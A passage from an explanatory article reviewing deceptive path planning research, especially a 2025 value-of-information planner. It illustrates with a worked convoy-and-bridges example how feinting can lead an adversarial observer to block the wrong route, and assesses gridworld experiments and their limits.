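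The agent also found out after every journey what the observer had believed, which is an unusual advantage. A firm that sends cash through a city would learn at most whether somebody had attacked the truck. The paper is unclear about whether the real goal changed between journeys. If it stayed the same for all 400, an observer could have learned it from where the agent ended up each time, without looking at the routes.

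### When a detour makes the journey shorter

The observers described so far try to identify the goal, and in the pirate races somebody chases the agent to it. An observer who can close roads can also lengthen the journey directly. Suppose the convoy's real goal is 20 kilometres away across an east bridge, and a decoy lies across a west bridge. The observer can close one bridge. Closing the east bridge adds 10 kilometres to a journey to the real goal, and closing the west bridge adds 8 kilometres to a journey to the decoy. She closes the bridge that she expects to delay the convoy more.

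| Convoy's route | Extra distance driven | Her probability for the real goal | Expected delay, east bridge | Expected delay, west bridge | Bridge closed | Total journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 km | 80% | 8.0 km | 1.6 km | East | 30 km |
| Between the two bridges | 1 km | 50% | 5.0 km | 4.0 km | East | 31 km |
| Towards the west bridge first | 3 km | 30% | 3.0 km | 5.6 km | West | 23 km |

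With no observer, the feint to the west would make the journey 15 per cent longer than the shortest route. With the observer, it makes the journey 23 per cent shorter than the honest journey, because the observer closes a bridge that the convoy doesn't need.

The middle route fails even though it is deceptive by the 2017 definition. Closing the east bridge does more damage, so the observer will close it unless she puts the probability of the real goal below 44 per cent. If closing the west bridge added 12 kilometres instead of 8, the limit would rise to 55 per cent. She could then leave the east bridge open while still thinking the real goal slightly more likely than the decoy. The convoy's success depends on which bridge she closes, and the ranking of the goals alone doesn't determine that.

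### The value-of-information model

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues made this kind of choice the basis of a planner in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025). Their observer has a list of possible interventions, each of which removes places or connections from the map or makes some of them more costly. She can carry out one. For each, she calculates

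*the sum, over all goals, of probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after the intervention*

and she picks the intervention with the highest result. Her probabilities come from the formula of Savas and colleagues. The agent can then plan its route to minimise either of two quantities:

- The first is the highest cost that the observer expects to be able to impose. Suttle and colleagues see this as a form of ambiguity.
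- The second is the cost that her chosen intervention would really impose on the journey to the real goal. They see this as a form of exaggeration.

Limiting the delay that the observer expects to cause is not always the same as limiting the delay she really causes. In the convoy example, the most delay she expects to cause is 8 kilometres on the direct route, 5 on the middle route and 5.6 on the feint, so a convoy that minimised this would choose the middle route and lose the east bridge. The delay she really causes is 10, 10 and 0 kilometres, so a convoy that minimised that would choose the feint. The example is simpler than the full model, which adds up these values over all the places on a route.

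The planner uses the same linear programs as the model of Savas and colleagues, with only a little more preparation to calculate costs for every pair of a goal and an intervention. Suttle and colleagues make an important simplification by having the observer calculate the cost of each intervention from the start of the journey, not from the agent's current position. She may therefore close a bridge that the agent has already crossed, which a real observer would be unlikely to do.

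### The gridworld comparisons

Suttle and colleagues tested both versions of the planner on two grid maps where the observer could place one obstacle on any of a few marked squares. They compared both versions with the exaggeration and ambiguity planners of Savas and colleagues, which don't account for interventions, and with a conservative planner, which plans for the worst possible obstacle regardless of what the observer believes.

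Each agent followed its plan until the observer placed the obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route to its goal. The measure was the total length of the journey divided by the length of the shortest route, averaged over ten settings of the discount factor that controls how far the agent strays. The results depended on when the observer acted. Each map had a period, which Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when a small change in the agent's position could greatly change the observer's beliefs and an obstacle could greatly lengthen the journey.

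| Map | Critical window | New planners against those that ignore interventions | New planners against the conservative planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | moves 1 to 5 | Shorter journeys | Shorter or similar |
| Second | moves 19 to 30 | Much shorter than exaggeration; mostly shorter than ambiguity up to move 26, then longer | Shorter or similar |

On the first map, the planners that ignore interventions nearly always chose a shortest route, which did nothing to draw the obstacle elsewhere. On the second, they often made useless detours because of decoys that couldn't affect the observer's choice, since none of her obstacles could lengthen a journey to them. The new planners ignored those decoys and feinted only when it could change where the observer put the obstacle.

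Suttle and colleagues published the journey lengths only as plots, so we can't compare a percentage saving with the 15 per cent extra cost reported in 2017. The lengths are also averaged over ten settings, mixing long, cautious routes with nearly direct ones. A user would choose one setting, and the averages don't show how well the best one did. The experiment shows that deception can shorten a journey, but it doesn't show how often this will happen, because it used only two maps, both designed to illustrate the method.

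### Why the timing matters

Outside the critical window, the new planners' advantage was unreliable, and on the first map the planners that ignore interventions had shorter journeys. The convoy example shows why. If the observer acts during the feint, the convoy drives 23 kilometres. If she waits until it has turned towards the east bridge but not yet crossed, she closes that bridge and the convoy drives 33. If she never acts, the convoy has wasted 3 kilometres.

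Suppose she always acts before the convoy crosses, and *q* is the probability that she does so during the feint. The convoy then drives 33 − 10*q* kilometres on average, compared with 30 if it takes the direct route. The feint saves distance only if *q* is above 30 per cent.

There may also be a better honest route than the direct one. If a 24-kilometre road avoids both bridges, the feint is worthwhile only if *q* is above 90 per cent. Comparing deception only with the shortest route can therefore overstate its usefulness. The conservative planner finds such safe roads, but it has to track what the agent knows about every possible intervention. The number of combinations doubles with each intervention, reaching 1,024 for ten, while the work of the new planners grows only in proportion to the number of interventions.

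A safe road also works whatever the observer believes. The feint relies on the observer taking the convoy's movements at face value, an assumption Suttle and colleagues keep from the earlier models. An observer who had learned to expect a feint would close the east bridge when she saw the convoy heading west. The convoy would then drive 33 kilometres, 10 per cent more than if it had headed straight for the east bridge and that bridge had been closed.
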